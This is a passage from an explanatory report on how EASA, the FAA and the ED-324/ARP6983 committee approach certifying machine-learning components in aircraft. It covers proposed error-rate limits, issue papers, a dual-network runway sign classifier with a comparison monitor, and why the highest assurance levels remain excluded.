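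Under LM-02, applicants define the acceptable levels themselves, including those for robustness, stability and expected performance. They record these levels in their planning documents, which makes it harder to choose convenient ones after seeing the results. EASA also doesn't prescribe tools or methods (*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*). Two applicants could therefore propose quite different levels for similar runway detectors, and EASA would have to judge each proposal on its merits.

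*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes common limits for models that output a number, such as one in a system that aligns a helicopter with a runway. An output fails if its error exceeds a tolerance, which comes from regulations, from an equivalent conventional system or from engineering judgement agreed with the authority. The exceedance rate is the share of test samples that fail. The last column below gives the FAA's hourly limits for comparison.

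| Worst effect of a misleading output | Exceedance rate, whole test set | Exceedance rate, worst parts of the ODD | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% − ε | 15% | 10⁻³ |
| Major | 5% − ε | 7.5% | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | 3% − ε | 4.5% | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | 1% − ε | 1.5% | 10⁻⁹ |

Here ε is the generalisation bound, which may fail with a probability of at most 0.0001. With 10,000 independent test samples, Hoeffding's inequality makes ε about 2.1%, so a model whose failure would be major can pass only if it exceeds the tolerance in at most 2.9% of samples. With fewer than about 1,850 samples, ε would be above 5%, and no model could pass.

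The limits for the worst parts of the ODD include no such margin. In an example in the thesis, the category for night and poor visibility has 96 samples. Five failures would be a rate of 5.2%, which is below the 7.5% limit for major effects, but the true rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence.

From the first row to the last, the proposed exceedance rate falls by a factor of 10, while the hourly limit falls by a factor of a million. The percentages therefore cannot replace the hourly limits. Dalla Corte chose the percentages to be ambitious but achievable and intends them to be used with monitors and other safeguards. He says the two most severe classes may need further study. Pai also set a limit of 10% of images for the "No Entry" sign detector, but he derived it from the hourly limit, which gives an authority a better reason to accept it.

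### From concept paper to European rules

The concept paper is not law. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA for now applies the paper's objectives to individual projects through special conditions and certification review items.

EASA is drafting general rules for AI, partly because of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, and Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. EASA responded to that section with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. The notice proposes general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, for systems that assist people or work with them.

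EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the rulemaking task and bases it on the 2024 concept paper, so the objectives above are a reasonable guide to the future rules. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that it would at first limit how critical an AI system may be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision. A strict reading would exclude most learned perception, since nobody can yet work out from a detector's weights how it reaches a decision.

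The public comment period on the proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A planned second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. When the consultation opened, Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the planned year for this second proposal, but it had not appeared by September. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of EASA's work running until 2027.

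EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap. Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. It also explores "advanced automation", in which a person supervises remotely or is not present.

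### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA considers existing law adequate for frozen models, but the UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* describes the current certification specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for machine learning systems.

The FAA settles new questions through issue papers rather than by writing general guidance first. In an issue paper, the FAA and an applicant record a certification problem and agree on a solution. The agency wants to begin with low-criticality functions and expand as it gains confidence. It also considers experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights good places to gain early experience.

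Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such case, a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function because it is only advisory, which puts it at level D. The company submitted test results and descriptions of the network, its ODD, and its training data and method. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can show compliance for the network. The approval covers the means of compliance, and the network still had to meet the usual assurance requirements. Cofer, one of Bezzecchi's co-authors, works for Collins.

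The case shows that a trained network can fit into the existing system, but the network's task is much easier than perception. Because the network imitates an existing algorithm, Collins can calculate the right answer for any test input. EASA similarly lets developers of networks that imitate an accurate model take all their test data from that model. A developer of a runway detector has no algorithm that supplies the right answer for a new photograph.

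At meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system. The last column gives the closest EASA objective for each.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Closest EASA objective |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the development data | LM-09 |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD and outside it | LM-13 |
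| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the error in use | LM-04, LM-14 |
| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the calculated output is | LM-04 |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input is disturbed | LM-12 |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | DM-07 |

The FAA's route produces decisions about real products sooner, but each agreement applies only to a particular case. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that authorities publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI, so that other applicants know what to expect.

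### Judging the process or the model

The two authorities normally rely on shared standards so that a manufacturer doesn't have to certify the same equipment twice by different methods. The planned shared standard for machine learning is ED-324/ARP6983, which a joint committee of EUROCAE and the American body SAE International is writing. Like EASA, the committee uses learning assurance and a W-shaped process. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, limits the first issue to frozen models trained on labelled examples, at levels C and D.

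The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, which ended in April 2025, and planned to publish the standard in June 2026. Its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

EASA mainly worries that the standard may not be ready in time for its rulemaking. The FAA's objection is more fundamental. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the deployed model.

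There is a strong case for judging the model itself, because the model is what the aircraft carries. A good process does not guarantee a good model, since the same team can train two networks identically except for the random seed and get different results. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any fixed model tested on independent images, however the developer trained it. Process evidence is also less informative than for conventional software, because a reviewer can find a mistake by reading a design document or a page of code, but not by reading a list of weights.

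Defenders of process evidence can reply that the model alone doesn't show whether its test was fair. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of new images, but 40% of its test images were also in the training set and it has memorised them. Its measured error rate is then 3%. Only the developers' data-handling records would reveal the problem. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues more broadly that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". When the required failure rate is too low to measure, the process provides much of the remaining evidence, as it does for level A software.

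SAE International and EUROCAE also say they consider results, and they describe their approach as performance-based. They use the process to limit errors and unintended behaviour that could affect the whole system.

For levels C and D, where the permitted failure rates are high enough to test in practice, the FAA is right to prioritize measurements of the deployed model. An authority can accept the error rate from a sound test without seeing the training curves or the reasons for choosing a type of network. But it needs to know where the test images came from, who labelled them and whether the developers had used them before. This is also evidence about the process, so a standard based only on measuring the finished model would be incomplete. Training records are more useful later, when a developer retrains the model and wants to reuse earlier evidence.

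### A runway sign classifier

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) took a perception system through a development process aimed at level C. The system uses a forward-facing camera to find and read the signs beside taxiways. They had already shown that a version with one network, used as an aid to pilots, met the objectives for level D. The new version could also warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft was about to cross a holding position without permission. A third version, for taxiing without a pilot, would need level A or B.

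The researchers adapted existing standards instead of waiting for new ones. They treated the data sets as the high-level software requirements, because the data determine what a network does. A wrong label is then a wrong requirement, and reviewers have to check the data for accuracy and consistency as they would check written requirements. To reach level C, they added a second network and a monitor that compares the two. These additions addressed the following requirements:

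| Requirement | Evidence | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Data match the written requirements | Tags on the data files for conditions such as airport, weather, time of day and distance | Whether simulated images match those of a real camera |
| The networks do not share data errors | Separate data sets from two flight simulators | Weaknesses common to both simulators |
| The networks do not share design errors | Different network designs, programming languages and developers | How often both networks misread the same sign |
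| The system blocks conflicting outputs | A monitor that compares the type of sign and the position of the box | Errors that both networks make |

The second network achieved an average precision of 100% on its simulated test set. EASA would prefer a test set collected mainly from real data, with simulation filling the gaps. The researchers left out the camera and its image processing, since developers can certify these by conventional methods.

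The monitor blocks the output if the two networks classify the sign differently or if their bounding boxes have an intersection over union below 0.32. The researchers chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, rather than deriving it from a limit on dangerous errors. Two boxes of the same size still pass when one is shifted sideways by half its width. This offset may be harmless if only the sign's meaning matters, but the safety assessment would have to show that.

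The ODD is small, with images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day. The researchers divide the distance to the sign, the height of the camera and its sideways offset into three ranges each. This makes 1,296 combinations, each a box in EASA's completeness check. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% in every box, the developers would need about 300 independent, error-free images in each, or about 390,000 in total.

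The distances to the sign range only from 10 to 16 metres. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres a second crosses that range in 0.6 seconds. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, so the aircraft would pass the sign even if the system recognised it at once. Automatic braking would therefore require slower taxiing or detection from further away.

The argument for level C depends on a rule in existing standards that allows two independent, dissimilar components at level D to support a function at level C. EASA's concept paper rules this out for learned components, so under its guidance both networks would have to meet level C. This requirement is reasonable as long as nobody has measured how often the two networks fail together. Gottschalk and colleagues found that their networks' errors were strongly correlated even though the networks differed in training data and architecture.

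### Why levels A and B remain excluded

EASA says it does not yet accept learned components at levels A and B because it has little experience of them in service and because means of compliance are not yet available for some of the hardest objectives at those levels. The committee behind ED-324/ARP6983 has set the same limit, so developers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for a level above C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B.

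Operating experience could eventually support level B. The fleet in the earlier examples could show a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour after ten failure-free years with a level C component, but the developer would have to keep the model frozen throughout and have an independent way to detect its errors. Level A would need other evidence, because the same fleet would take 1,000 years to show the required rate.

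The missing means of compliance would have to include three things that do not yet exist for camera images: a way to show stability throughout the ODD, not just around selected images; a test of data completeness that depends less on expert judgement; and generalisation bounds small enough to be useful at failure rates of 10⁻⁷ per hour or below.

Some networks with few inputs are much closer to being certifiable. For example, the safety net that Christensen and colleagues built corrects every error their collision-avoidance networks make at the grid points. EASA's exclusion depends only on the assurance level, so it covers these networks as well as runway detectors. Networks whose developers can check every possible input would be a sensible first exception.

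A runway detector would need a different route, and its developer could combine a level C network with a monitor and a fallback that both meet level A, as in runtime assurance. EASA would first have to lift its ban on giving a learned component a lower level than the function it serves, which it intends to revisit when it has more experience with machine learning. To justify lifting the ban, an applicant would need to measure how often the monitor misses the network's actual errors and show that the fallback works wherever the camera is used during the approach.
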